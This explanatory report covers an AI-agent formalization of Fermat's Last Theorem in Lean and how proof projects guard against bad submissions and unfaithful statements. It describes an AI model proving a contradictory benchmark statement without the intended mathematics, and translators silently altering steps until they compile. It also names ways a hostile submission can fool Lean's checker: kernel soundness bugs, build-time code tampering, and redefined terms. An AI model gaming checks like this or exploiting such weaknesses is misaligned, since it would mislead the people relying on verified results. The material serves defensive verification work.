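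Building everything from scratch takes 5 hours and 52 minutes on a machine with 96 processor cores and 512 GiB of memory. On eight similar cores it would take about three days, if the work divided evenly and there was enough memory. Buzzard found that the proof took nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib, though it has about six times as many lines. About 11,700 files set their own limits on how much computation Lean may use on a proof, some up to 2,000 times the default, while Mathlib has five such settings.

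The agents also proved only as much of each famous theorem as they needed. The results they call Mazur's theorem and Ribet's theorem are restricted versions, and their definition of modularity applies to one chosen equation for a curve, not to the curve itself. The project's documentation warns against citing any of these results as a formalization of the general theorem. The restrictions follow from having a single theorem as the goal, not from isolation, since the Imperial project could also have aimed for the narrowest sufficient versions. A mathematician who needs Ribet's theorem for another purpose may have to prove a more general version first.

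A shared repository doesn't guarantee a reusable library either. Rammal and colleagues formalized each of their 26 textbooks as a separate project, so different books can define the same concept in incompatible ways. According to slides from Meta (2026), the result is not yet up to Mathlib's standard and needs human curation.

### Why the proof can't enter Mathlib

Some of the obstacles are mechanical. Mathlib limits files to 1,500 lines, and over 900 files in the Fermat proof are longer. Mathlib also requires a written explanation of every definition and major theorem, but the published proof has no comments because Anthropic removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with project bookkeeping. Agents could probably fix most of these faults. Making the theorems general enough for other mathematicians to use would be harder, because it would require new mathematics in Lean.

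Even a tidy version would have to pass human review. A maintainer reading ten lines a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 11 years to read 13 million lines. The maintainers already have a backlog. According to The Next Web, Buzzard, one of the maintainers, put the number of open pull requests in September 2026 at around 3,000, including more than 600 active in the review queue. Roughly 300 were waiting in 2025.

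thequantummilkman notes in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance* that AI has contributed to this growth. Buzzard says most AI-generated submissions are poor, so reviewers are reluctant to look at them. Mathlib also doesn't currently accept reviews by AI. According to Claude's assessment, Mathlib's rules require contributors to disclose their use of language models and to understand everything the AI wrote. Nobody could honestly meet the second requirement for the whole Fermat proof. Lean can't check whether a contributor has met these requirements, so an untrusted contributor can't get a proof into the library.

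Members of the Lean community were already debating what to do about machine-written proofs before the Fermat run. Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin have proposed a separate library, called "merely true", that would divert AI-generated contributions from Mathlib's queue. The name describes a standard closer to Prove2Me's than to Mathlib's. In a Lean community discussion in February 2026, one participant objected that relying on machines to hold such code together could become expensive, and that compile times would probably rise sharply. The Fermat proof takes six hours to build, which supports the prediction about compile times.

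Another option is to make human review faster. Joseph Myers suggested that AI could do the more mechanical parts, as it already does for changes to the Linux operating system. Morrison (2026), in *botbaki*, replied with a link to a tool for this purpose. People would still have to decide whether a definition is right for the library, which is the part of review that takes experience.

Claude's assessment recommends leaving the Fermat code outside Mathlib and using it as a reference. Mathematicians could write general versions of the missing theory, such as modular curves, and consult the agents' files for how the details work in Lean. This would save some of the effort of formalizing the theory, but they would still have to design and review it.

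### Is a correct proof enough?

Buzzard called the Fermat proof an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a statement to Anthropic. He said it showed that machine-written formal mathematics is now robust enough to build on, because the proof has many layers and each relies on the ones below. On his blog, Xena, however, he wrote that the proof taught mathematicians essentially nothing about Fermat's Last Theorem. He was already 99.9% sure that the existing proof was right, and most number theorists were completely sure.

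He still has to finish the additions to Mathlib and the guide to the modern proof that he promised his funder. He guesses that Anthropic won't write such a guide, because it will consider the job done. The Imperial project is also working towards a general modularity lifting theorem, whereas the agents proved only the case they needed.

Some readers, though not Anthropic, have replied that the agents' job was to produce a correct proof and that nothing else matters. A commenter on Hacker News recalled Buzzard saying many times that he wouldn't care how big or ugly a formal proof of the theorem was, as long as there was one. Another answered that they cared more about foundations for future proofs and human understanding than about this particular result. In a separate thread there, a third commenter said the real victory would come when the proof was concise enough for Mathlib.

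The agents produced a correct proof, but hardly anyone doubted Fermat's Last Theorem, so the proof is worth less than a correct proof of a theorem that experts are unsure about. Most of the run's value must come from something other than correctness. The run shows that agents can formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics, even if the code is ugly. It is much less useful as a foundation for other people's work, because the duplication and the restricted theorems limit what they can reuse.

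The argument from correctness is stronger for less settled mathematics. Buzzard has doubts about parts of the literature on the Langlands program, a large set of conjectures and theorems connecting number theory with other fields, where some papers rely on results that are supposedly "known to the experts". Formalizing those papers would show exactly what they assume. The argument is also stronger for new proofs by AI, which Buzzard says currently take people a lot of effort to check. Anthropic reports that it has formalized many of Claude's recent results while Claude was still working on them, and that Claude seems to use the partial proofs to test its ideas. An unreadable formal proof would be useful in all these cases, even if somebody later had to write a better one.

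## Guarding the checker against a bad submission

Nobody will read all 13 million lines of the Fermat proof, so anyone who believes it relies on the programs that accepted it. Any project that takes proofs from strangers also relies on such programs. The trusted base of a proof is everything that must work correctly to ensure that an accepted proof is valid.

### What has to work

For a proof in Lean, the trusted base has up to five parts:

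- The kernel. Lean's logic must be consistent, and the kernel must apply it correctly.
- The axioms. If one is false, the kernel can correctly derive false theorems from it.
- The compiler, for proofs that use it. Some proofs run a compiled program and accept its answer without a kernel check.
- The build system, which compiles the files and stores the results. A Lean file can run any code it likes during the build, so a hostile one could tamper with the computer before anyone checks the proof.
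- The final statement and its definitions, which people have to read.

The protection a project needs depends on who might submit. Lean's guidance on validating proofs separates honest submissions, which may contain mistakes and buggy tactics, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or are written to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. For everyday honest work, the two blue check marks in the editor are enough. The guidance recommends its strictest check for proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and unaligned AI.

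An unproved submission can look proved in several ways. Its own proof may be complete but depend on a lemma, several files away, that still contains `sorry`. The contributor may have declared the hardest step as an axiom, or relied on a compiled program that gives a wrong answer. Code that runs during the build can add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it, or change the notation so that the theorem a reader sees isn't the one Lean proved.

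The kernel may also have a bug. Bolan and colleagues describe a soundness bug as one that lets someone obtain a kernel-approved proof of `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Every other statement follows from `False`, so one such bug is enough to "prove" anything.

### Compiled code and the list of axioms

The command `#print axioms` exposes the first three of these problems, since it lists any use of `sorry`, custom axioms or compiled calculations. An honest project may have good reasons to use compiled calculations, because the kernel may be far too slow for a proof that has to check millions of cases. Lean calls this native evaluation and, since version 4.29, has recorded each such calculation as a separate axiom with `_native` in its name.

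A theorem can depend on many axioms. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports that its final theorem depends on the three standard axioms and 1,215 native ones. A reader who accepts the theorem is trusting the compiler on 1,215 calculations, though a single compiler bug could affect many of them.

Native evaluation can go wrong without an attacker. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) proves that 23 is the fewest multiplications needed to multiply two 3 × 3 matrices when all arithmetic is modulo 2. The proof depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, a C compiler and an arithmetic library. When the authors tested a toy program with a library compiled from an earlier version of its definition, Lean accepted a proof of `False`. So they reran about 1% of the real calculations without the compiled library.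 A sample that small would probably miss a single wrong result, but it has a good chance of exposing a stale library that affects many results. They also wrote a second proof in which the kernel does every calculation.

The security company Trail of Bits found a more surprising failure while using GPT-5.6 to test a new code review method. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, published in September 2026, shows Lean 4.33.1 displaying its blue check marks beside a tiny and obviously bogus proof of the theorem. The fault was in a low-level function that extracts part of a text. For certain extreme inputs, the function's logical definition gave an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. A proof that used both versions could establish that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything else.

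The kernel correctly derived the theorem from the axioms it received, but one of them was a false claim about the result of a calculation. `#print axioms` listed that axiom after the three standard ones, so anyone who ran the command would have seen that the proof relied on compiled code. Lean's developers merged a first fix, for a related memory problem, about three hours after the report, and removed the disagreement itself within five days. All stable versions up to 4.33.1 had the bug.

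A project that rejects every axiom outside the standard three is safe from this class of errors, but it can't use native evaluation for fast calculation. Its proofs can also be checked by separate programs. Those programs have no access to Lean's compiler, so they can't check proofs that use native evaluation.

### Replaying the proof

If code adds a theorem without the kernel checking it, `#print axioms` won't list the theorem, because it isn't an axiom. lean4checker guards against this by replaying the proofs. It reads the definitions and proofs that Lean stored during the build and sends them all through the kernel again, which rejects any theorem without a valid proof. The replay also catches bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for example when it processes several proofs in parallel.

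Lean's developers recommend running lean4checker as part of every automatic build, partly to deter simple attacks. It won't stop a sophisticated attacker, because it assumes that the stored files have a valid format, and someone could craft one that doesn't. The build may also have run hostile code on the same machine before lean4checker starts. And when lean4checker replays a proof successfully, that shows only that some theorem has a proof. If the submission has altered a definition, the theorem may not be the one the project asked for.

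### Comparing the proof with a trusted file

The next tool, comparator, addresses these weaknesses. The project writes a challenge file containing the statement it wants proved, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The contributor sends a solution file containing the same theorem with a proof. As Lean's *Comparator* describes, the tool then:

1. builds both files in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files the code can change;
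2. exports the results to a simple format, which it reads outside the sandbox;
3. checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, directly or indirectly;
4. checks that the proof uses only axioms on a permitted list;
5. replays the whole solution through the kernel.

The third step catches a contributor who changes the notation or quietly redefines a term. The first two prevent hostile code in the solution from running in the same place as the final check. The project still has to trust the sandbox, the operating system, comparator and everything the challenge file imports. It also must not compile the solution before running comparator, because hostile code could then alter the challenge.

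Comparator gives weaker protection when the challenge leaves a definition for the contributor to fill in, so someone has to check that definition as well. Suppose a project wants to know whether a conjecture is true. It leaves a statement C blank and asks for a proof that the conjecture holds exactly when C does, hoping that the contributor will fill in "true" or "false". The contributor can instead fill in the conjecture itself. The theorem is then that the conjecture holds exactly when it holds, and comparator accepts the trivial proof.

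### Independent kernels

Replaying a proof through the same kernel repeats that kernel's mistakes, so a careful project also checks the proof with a kernel that other people wrote. The best known is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Another, lean4lean, is written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) reports that this kernel could check all of Mathlib and was 20% to 50% slower than the official one. Because Lean can express theorems about Lean programs, Carneiro also proved parts of the checker correct.

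In the summer of 2026, people found several soundness bugs in the official kernel within a few weeks. Patrick Hulin found one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers released a fix on 22 July. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting the bug required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel, so comparator was not affected.

The next bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. (The conjecture is that if you start with any positive integer and repeatedly halve it if it's even, or triple it and add 1 if it's odd, you eventually reach 1.) The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old copy of nanoda. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) confirms that the kernel bug could also defeat comparator.

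*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian's post of extracts from the developers' account, explains how two separately written checkers with different bugs could accept the same false proof. The official kernel failed to check one part of certain definitions. The old version of nanoda checked that part but missed one kind of error, and the false proof had that error in the part the kernel skipped. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had adapted that section from the official code.

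The earlier one-in-a-million figure for two independent checkers doesn't apply to an attacker who knows a bug in each and can write a proof that exploits both. A second kernel still makes the attack harder, since one bug is no longer enough, but only if the project keeps both kernels up to date. Writing a checker in a different programming language doesn't make it independent if the author copied the design, as lean4lean's shared bug shows.

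An honest user was very unlikely to meet the Collatz bug. Only code that sent a definition directly to the kernel could trigger it, because the part of Lean that handles ordinary files catches the faulty term first. The developers fixed the bug within days, along with several others found in the review that followed. The release of 10 August, described in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), fixed one more bug that could defeat comparator if comparator used only the official kernel. People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out.

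According to an earlier edition of Lean's guidance, comparator used only the official kernel. The current edition recommends the `--paranoid` setting, which runs several kernels. Lean now comes with nanoda, lean4lean and two formally verified kernels, con-leche and con-ron. The extra checking takes little time. In the Lean Kernel Arena, a public test of checkers, the official kernel took about 34 minutes of processor time to check Mathlib, and nanoda took 16.

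The Arena also tests whether checkers reject invalid proofs. In late November 2026 it had 36 entries and 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean rejected all 97, while some less established checkers accepted at least one. lean4lean also rejected seven valid proofs, an error that would waste a contributor's time but couldn't let a false theorem through. These results are reassuring, but the tests cover only tricks that people have already thought of.

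### Rechecking the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

When Prove2Me marked Fermat's Last Theorem as proved, it had checked the cards only one at a time, so the claim that they fitted together depended on the platform's own records. One of the agents explained this to the project's readers 25 minutes later and suggested they call the theorem "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

The composition argument requires that each proof pass against the exact statements it cites, that the dependency graph have no cycle, and that the proofs assume nothing else. Anthropic's timeline of the Lean proof describes four steps that test these requirements.

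| Step | What the team did | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| Recompiling the cards | Compiled all 29,511 from source outside the platform | Each proof passes against the statements it cites |
| Building one project | Compiled the whole tree together, with a build that fails if the final theorem uses `sorry` or any axiom beyond the standard three | All three requirements at once |
| Running comparator | Compared the final statement with a reference file that imports only Mathlib, checked the axioms and replayed the proof | No extra assumptions, and the right final statement |
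| Running nanoda | Checked every definition and proof with a separate kernel | Each proof passes, even if the official kernel has a bug that nanoda doesn't share |

The agents had planned to test all three requirements in the first step. If that succeeded, the composition argument would already apply, but people would have to trust the programs that compared the types and searched for cycles. The single build removed the need for those programs. Lean can't compile files that import each other in a circle, and once the real proofs are in place, a proof that relied on a slightly different version of a lemma will usually fail to compile. If it does compile, it is valid for the version that is there. An agent had estimated that preparing this build would take about a week, but the team finished within two days.

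The last two steps mostly guard against faults in the checking software. Anthropic ran nanoda with small, published patches that make it faster without changing the rules for accepting a proof. A mistake in those patches could still weaken the check, but it would matter only if the official kernel had also accepted something false.

The Trail of Bits bug can't have affected the result, because a proof that depends only on the three standard axioms doesn't use native evaluation. The code also now uses Lean 4.33, which includes the kernel fixes from July and August. The remaining risks are that Lean's logic is inconsistent, that both kernels share an unknown bug or have bugs that happen to coincide, and that comparator and the build are both faulty. None of these seems likely, especially since the agents were following a proof that experts had already accepted.

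The final statement is also unusually easy to check, because it involves only positive integers, addition and powers. A mistake in the agents' restricted definitions of modularity and other advanced concepts could at worst have kept them from finishing the proof, and could not have weakened the theorem. Most theorems in modern research can't be stated without such definitions, so a mistake in a definition can change what has been proved.

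## Statements and definitions, which the checker cannot judge

A formal statement is faithful if it means what its writers intended. Lean can't check this, so a project that accepts proofs from strangers still needs someone to read its statements for mistakes, which can be very small.

### Three small mistakes

The hypotheses of a theorem may contradict each other. This example adapts one from Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*:

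```
theorem strange (n : ℕ) (h₁ : n < 3) (h₂ : 5 < n) : n = 100 := by
  omega
```

No natural number is both less than 3 and greater than 5, so the theorem has no counterexample. The tactic `omega`, which handles integer arithmetic, finds the contradiction, and the kernel accepts the proof. Mathematicians call such a theorem vacuous. It is true but gives no information about any number.

Contradictions are harder to spot in longer statements. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a Lean version of an olympiad problem about an infinite word that repeats with minimal period N. The translation expressed "minimal" by requiring that no number smaller than N is a period, but did not exclude 0. Shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period and no word could meet the requirement. An AI model proved the Lean statement by deriving a contradiction from the hypotheses,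 without doing any of the intended mathematics.

An author may also leave out a hypothesis. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 0 − 1 is 0. The following theorem needs its hypothesis `h`:

```
theorem restore (n m : ℕ) (h : m ≤ n) : n - m + m = n := by
  omega
```

Without `h` the statement is false, because 0 − 1 + 1 is 1, not 0. This kind of mistake is common in AI-written statements. *MathlibLemma* (2026) reports that 25 of the 31 AI-written lemmas that failed an audit lacked a hypothesis and five more were false as stated, often because of Lean's conventions for degenerate cases.

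Finally, a definition may differ from the usual one in a few cases. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) imagines a library that defines "prime" to exclude 2 and 3:

```
def IsPrime (p : ℕ) : Prop := Nat.Prime p ∧ 3 < p

theorem prime_mod_six (p : ℕ) (h : IsPrime p) :
  p % 6 = 1 ∨ p % 6 = 5
```

The theorem (shown here without its proof) is that every `IsPrime` number leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6. This is correct, but a reader who sees only the theorem will take it to be about all primes, which would be false because 2 and 3 are counterexamples.

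Of these mistakes, only the missing hypothesis is likely to be found without anyone looking for it. It makes the statement false, so a contributor who tries to prove it will eventually get stuck and ask why. Contradictory hypotheses and odd definitions leave a true statement with a valid proof, which would pass the kernel, the axiom list, comparator and every independent checker.

### False statements in real projects

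An informal account of the Freiman–Ruzsa theorem can leave out the word "non-empty", because no reader would apply the theorem to an empty set, but the Lean statement needs it. An empty set has no sums, so it satisfies the theorem's hypothesis for every K. Without the word, the theorem would therefore imply that a subgroup with no members exists, which is impossible because every subgroup contains the string of all zeros. The project's page, *The Polynomial Freiman-Ruzsa Conjecture*, includes the word.

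The measurability hypotheses that Tao reported missing from that project's blueprint were of the same kind. A random quantity is measurable if one can assign probabilities to the statements one wants to make about its value. Almost every quantity in a paper like this one is measurable, so authors seldom mention it. But Lean's probability theorems require it, which is presumably how the volunteers noticed the omission.

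The lemma that lacked a boundary condition in the sensitivity project was `gotsman_linial`. Chen and colleagues report that its corrected version, `gotsman_linial_with_zero`, completed that whole branch of the proof.

In the Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's timeline of the Lean proof records that these checks caught several false statements early. On the ninth day, for example, an agent found that a statement labelled K1 was false as written. The agents corrected it and finished the branch that depended on it in less than three hours.

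The reviewing agents also made mistakes. On the last morning, one of them reported that it had passed a false lemma about "model domination". It had argued one case in words instead of computing it. Another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone wrote a proof.

About an hour and a half before the run ended that evening, an agent objected to another lemma that a reviewer had passed. The lemma relied on the rule that if r times F equals r times G, then F equals G. This holds for ordinary numbers when r isn't zero, but the lemma was about maps into a space where addition works more like hours on a clock. Twice 1 o'clock and twice 7 o'clock are both 2 o'clock. The cancellation would have been valid if the maps respected addition, but the lemma's statement didn't require that. The reviewer rechecked its argument, found the mistake and decided to post a correction.

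### How often translations go wrong

In agent-run projects, AI systems write most of the statements as well as the proofs. In *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*, Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) estimated that only about 43% of the statements their system proved were faithful to the original problem. They tested it on 378 short-answer problems from a standard test set. One small language model proposed answers, and another, with 7 billion parameters, translated each problem and answer into Lean. Automatic proof search then proved 314 of the resulting statements.

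One annotator examined 45 examples from the run, and the team weighted the results by how common each type of statement was. About 40% of the proved statements were arithmetic identities, and all six that the annotator read were faithful. Another 33% made some true claim about the numbers involved, and none of the six that the annotator read was faithful. One of these, for a problem whose answer is 129, was that some number greater than 125 equals 129. A further 23% stated only that something equals itself.

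Six examples of each type are too few for a precise estimate. The true rate of faithful translation could be about 60% for the arithmetic identities, or nearly 40% for the second type, and either would change the total by 13 to 16 percentage points. The translating model was also far weaker than the models now used to run large projects.

*Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested stronger systems on graduate-level mathematics. A tool-using agent produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements but counted as faithful for only 57.7%, so about a third of the code that compiled was not counted as faithful. Some of these failures were misjudgments or came from ambiguous source statements. Across systems, the gap between the compiling and faithful rates ranged from 1.3 to 29.5 percentage points.

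Research projects have the problem too. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) ran their own checks on 617 pairs of informal and formal statements from six research-level projects. Experts reviewed the pairs that the checks flagged and found defects in 205, a third of all the pairs. The translation was wrong in 184 of these and the source in 21.

Translators may also do worst when the source contains an error, which is when a formal check is most needed. *LeanSide* (2026) presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time. Experts judged the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps, but for 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a dozen cases the student had made a small slip, such as forgetting to transpose a matrix, so its dimensions no longer matched. Lean rejected the literal translation, and the system revised it until it compiled, which silently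 repaired the student's mistake.

### Why a wrong lemma can't spoil a faithful theorem

These rates would be alarming if every statement in a project had to be faithful. But suppose that the final theorem is faithful, and that Lean has accepted its proof using only the standard axioms. Mistakes in the intermediate steps then do no harm to the theorem:

- A false lemma has no proof, so the final theorem stays unproved until someone replaces the lemma.
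- A vacuous lemma has a proof, but anyone who wants to apply it must first prove its contradictory hypotheses. They can do that only while reasoning from an assumption that is itself false, as in a proof by contradiction, and there it is legitimate.
- A badly chosen definition is only an abbreviation. Someone could replace it everywhere with the text it stands for, and the proof would still be valid. With the faulty `IsPrime`, for instance, nobody could apply `prime_mod_six` to 2, because they would have to prove that 2 is greater than 3.

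A wrong lemma can therefore block the proof but can't make the final theorem false. Most of the 205 defects Mei and Douglas found are probably of this kind, since each of the six projects supplied about a hundred statements and few of those can be main theorems. Chen and colleagues rely on the same argument when they let agents publish intermediate lemmas that no person has read. They warn that a flawed statement contaminates every proof that imports it, but the damage is wasted work.

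Fermat's Last Theorem is close to an ideal case because its statement is elementary. Anthropic's build also derives Mathlib's version of the theorem from the agents' version, so a reader doesn't have to rely on the agents' wording.

The main theorem of the Liquid Tensor Experiment is at the other extreme. Its statement takes only a few lines of Lean, and the conclusion is that a construction called Ext gives zero in certain cases. Commelin and Topaz point out that evil contributors could have defined Ext to be zero in every case, which would make the theorem trivial. A subtle, honest mistake could have a similar effect. The statement depends on several thousand definitions, most of them in Mathlib, and the argument about harmless errors doesn't apply to any of them.

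The argument also doesn't cover results that a theorem assumes, because they are part of its statement. *The Lebrun--Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026) proves cases of a conjecture in geometry, and its Lean version at first assumed some published results. If one of these were false as written in Lean, the main theorems would be vacuous. Buzzard's plan to derive Fermat's Last Theorem from results known in the 1980s carries the same risk. Stating one of those results slightly too strongly could make the derivation worthless, even though the conclusion is about whole numbers.

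To look for such errors, the geometry project had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a case of the conjecture that the team thought was out of reach, or to find a counterexample to one of the assumptions. The agent failed to prove that case, but it found wrong claims in two of the published sources. The team then proved the assumed results in Lean one by one. Each proof turned an assumption into an intermediate lemma, whose exact wording no longer affects what the main theorem means.

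### Reading the audited core

A project can decide in advance which statements people will read. This audited core consists of the final theorem, the definitions it uses and a few key lemmas. Checking the key lemmas early keeps contributors from building on a false one, though people don't need to check them to trust the theorem. On Prove2Me, an agent can draft the core, but the captain has to confirm every statement individually, and a moderator reviews the mission before it opens.

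The core can be tiny compared with the project. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) collects its main theorems, and every definition they need beyond Mathlib, in a 170-line file that is less than 1% of the project's length. About a quarter of those 170 lines are due to move into Mathlib, whose maintainers will review them.

A short file can still be hard to judge. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined a large release of AI-generated proofs and calculated that people need to read only 0.263% of the Lean code. But the release's 38 theorem statements depend on 218 new definitions, including new versions of Turing machines and of NP, a standard class of computational problems, although the files import all of Mathlib. A few hundred lines are quick to read, but it takes an expert to decide whether 60 new definitions correctly describe spherical codes. According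 to the laboratory's own records, no human expert in the subject had checked them.

A definition can also change after someone has approved it. Che and colleagues give as an example a function `clamp lo hi x`, which moves `x` into the interval from `lo` to `hi`. One can define it as `max lo (min hi x)` or as `min hi (max lo x)`, and the two agree whenever `lo` is at most `hi`. But `clamp 5 0 7` is 5 under the first definition and 0 under the second. If a contributor switches from one to the other, every proof in the example still compiles, and the text of the theorems about `clamp` doesn't change.

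The tool that Che and colleagues built records what a reviewer approved, including the definitions it depends on, and flags it for another review when any of that changes. They tested the tool on 229 pairs of successive versions of Mathlib files, treating all 12,898 theorems as approved. It flagged 118 theorems, 78 of which had the same text as before.

### Translating Lean back into mathematics

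Many mathematicians can't read Lean, so they can't audit a core directly. Prove2Me gives the Lean statement and its definitions to an agent, which writes out in ordinary mathematics what the code literally asserts. A person then compares this "read-back" with the source. The agent isn't shown the source, because if it knew the intended theorem, it might write that down instead. In a mission on one of Paul Erdős's problems, the read-back showed that a hypothesis allowed n to be 0 and that two sets in the statement didn't have to be related. A person skimming the code could easily have missed both.

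But even an accurate read-back may not reveal what a statement implies. Mei and Douglas were formalizing a reference work on special functions that includes a formula for the zeros of a function called the Fresnel integral. The zeros are points in the plane, and the source lists them by distance from the origin. The Lean version listed them from left to right. Some zeros lie as close as you like to the left edge of the region, so there is no leftmost zero to start the list, and the hypotheses therefore contradict each other. The read-back check passed this statement as faithful, as did every other AI judge they tried.

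A mechanical test caught the mistake by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary statement. The proof still compiled, which usually means that the hypotheses are contradictory.

A read-back also can't detect an error in the source. One set of graduate-level problems included the false claim that a certain error bound holds with a single constant C. For the function eᶻ, the claim would require |z| ≤ C|z|² for all small z. Dividing by |z|² gives C ≥ 1/|z|, which no constant satisfies as z approaches 0. The Lean version translated this claim faithfully, and only a program that tried actual numbers found the error.

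Mei and Douglas combined AI judges with these mechanical tests. Across three sets of labelled statements, 2% to 9% of those that passed were wrong, compared with 4% to 16% when GPT-5.5 judged alone. But the combined method also flagged 15% to 45% of the correct statements, which somebody then has to review. Using more AI reviewers may not help much. *M2F* (2026) makes human audit the only test of faithfulness, because AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the model that wrote the statements.

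### Testing a definition by how it behaves

Several thousand definitions are too many to read, so Commelin and Topaz propose judging them by their consequences. They call this abductive reasoning: if a defined object has the properties mathematicians expect, the definition is probably right. Their team published a folder of test lemmas for the objects in the liquid theorem. One shows that Ext, applied in degree 1 to two copies of the integers modulo n, gives the integers modulo n, which rules out a definition of Ext that always gives zero.

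Another lemma in the folder shows that Lean's real numbers form a complete ordered field. Any two complete ordered fields are the same apart from the names of their elements, so a definition that passes this test must be right. Most test lemmas are less conclusive because they check only a few properties. The faulty `IsPrime` would pass tests that 5 and 7 are prime, that 9 isn't, and that there are infinitely many primes. Only a test on 2 or 3 would expose it, so the most useful tests are often those of edge cases, such as zero, the empty set and the smallest example.

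Commelin and Topaz add that trivializing mistakes are quite rare in practice, because an honest mathematician writes a formal proof with a mental picture of the objects and would probably notice if a hard theorem suddenly became easy. This argument is much weaker for AI agents, as the olympiad problem with the contradictory period shows, and a contributor paid for each accepted proof might notice the mistake and keep quiet.

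Programs can generate some tests. The tool by Che and colleagues searches for counterexamples, tries to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses, and removes each hypothesis to see whether the theorem needs it. They tried it on 1,527 statements that people had labelled. When the tool flagged a statement, it was right 88% to 96% of the time, depending on how strictly they counted. But it caught only 5% to 8% of the unfaithful statements. The rest were true and consistent but about the wrong thing, which only a comparison with the informal version could reveal.

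### Which jobs can go to untrusted contributors

A project can let anyone prove a fixed statement and invent intermediate lemmas and definitions, as long as the final statement doesn't use them. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that also separates checking statements from checking proofs. An AI model judges whether a Lean statement matches the paper being formalized, but an ordinary program determines whether the statement has a complete proof. The model may wrongly label a statement as faithful, but it can't make an unproved result count as proved.

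Untrusted contributors can also look for faults in the core. Someone who thinks a statement is false can submit a disproof, and someone who thinks it is vacuous can submit a proof that its hypotheses contradict each other. Lean can check both. If someone complains that a definition excludes 2, a trusted person can confirm it in seconds.

Lean cannot check a stranger's report that a definition is correct or that a read-back matches its source. The project therefore needs people whose judgment it already trusts to approve the final statement, its definitions, the list of assumed results and any later changes to them. Almost anyone could do this for Fermat's Last Theorem, but for a theorem in liquid mathematics the project would need one of the few people who know the subject.

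## Arguments in ordinary language judged one step at a time

Lean can't check whether a statement means what its authors intended, so people have to argue about that in ordinary language, as they do about almost everything else. Dividing up such an argument like a formal proof, with each person judging one step and nobody reading the whole, can fail even when the argument is very short.

### A word that changes its meaning

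Suppose a company gives a drug to 10,000 patients and a placebo to another 10,000. The drug lowers blood pressure by an average of 1 millimetre of mercury. Three judges each see one step of the company's argument:

1. Chance alone would almost never produce this difference between such large groups, so the drug reduces blood pressure significantly.
2. High blood pressure causes strokes, so a drug that reduces it significantly will greatly lower a patient's risk of a stroke.
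3. This drug reduces blood pressure significantly, and any drug that does so will greatly lower a patient's risk of a stroke. So this drug will greatly lower a patient's risk of a stroke.

A statistician accepts the first step, a doctor accepts the second and a logician accepts the third. Each is right about the step as they read it, but the conclusion is false, because a fall of 1 millimetre makes little difference to anyone's risk. The statistician takes "significantly" to mean that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, while the doctor takes it to mean that the difference is large.

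In Lean these would be two separate definitions, and the third step would fail with a type error. The company could get the same protection in English by replacing the word with a number, such as "by at least 10 millimetres", and the statistician would then reject the first step. But somebody has to notice that the word needs replacing, and none of the three judges has reason to suspect it.

### Factored cognition and relay programming

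The research organization Ought (2018) coined the term "factored cognition" for answering hard questions by splitting the thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who doesn't know the whole problem. The factored cognition hypothesis is that people can split most hard reasoning this way. If so, many people with little time or expertise could together check work that none of them could check alone, including the work of an AI system more capable than they are.

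Relay programming was an early test of this. A programmer works on a hard puzzle for about ten minutes, then hands over code and notes to someone who has never seen the puzzle. One such puzzle is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of the digits are cubes. (The digits of 41063625, which is 345³, can be rearranged to make exactly two other cubes.) A good programmer might solve this in a few hours but would make little progress in ten minutes.

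Ought and others tried relays with volunteers. In one relay, the group needed a fast test for primes to solve a programming problem. Someone could write that test in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem, but somebody else first had to realize that the group needed it and explain this in the notes. The trials were informal, and they are better evidence about what makes a handover work than about how often relays succeed. The result of a programming relay is also easier to check than most arguments, because anyone can run the finished program.

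### Ought's experiment with film reviews

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) tested the hypothesis on arguments. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or at least 90% sure that it was false. Either way, the expert wrote an argument for the claim, made of subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

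Each judge saw one step of an argument, without reading the review, and estimated how likely the step was to be valid. One judge might see a subclaim with its quotations, while another saw the main claim with its subclaims and had to assume the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and an argument passed only if every step passed. Ought collected 2,722 judgments.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
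|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations (one step) | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
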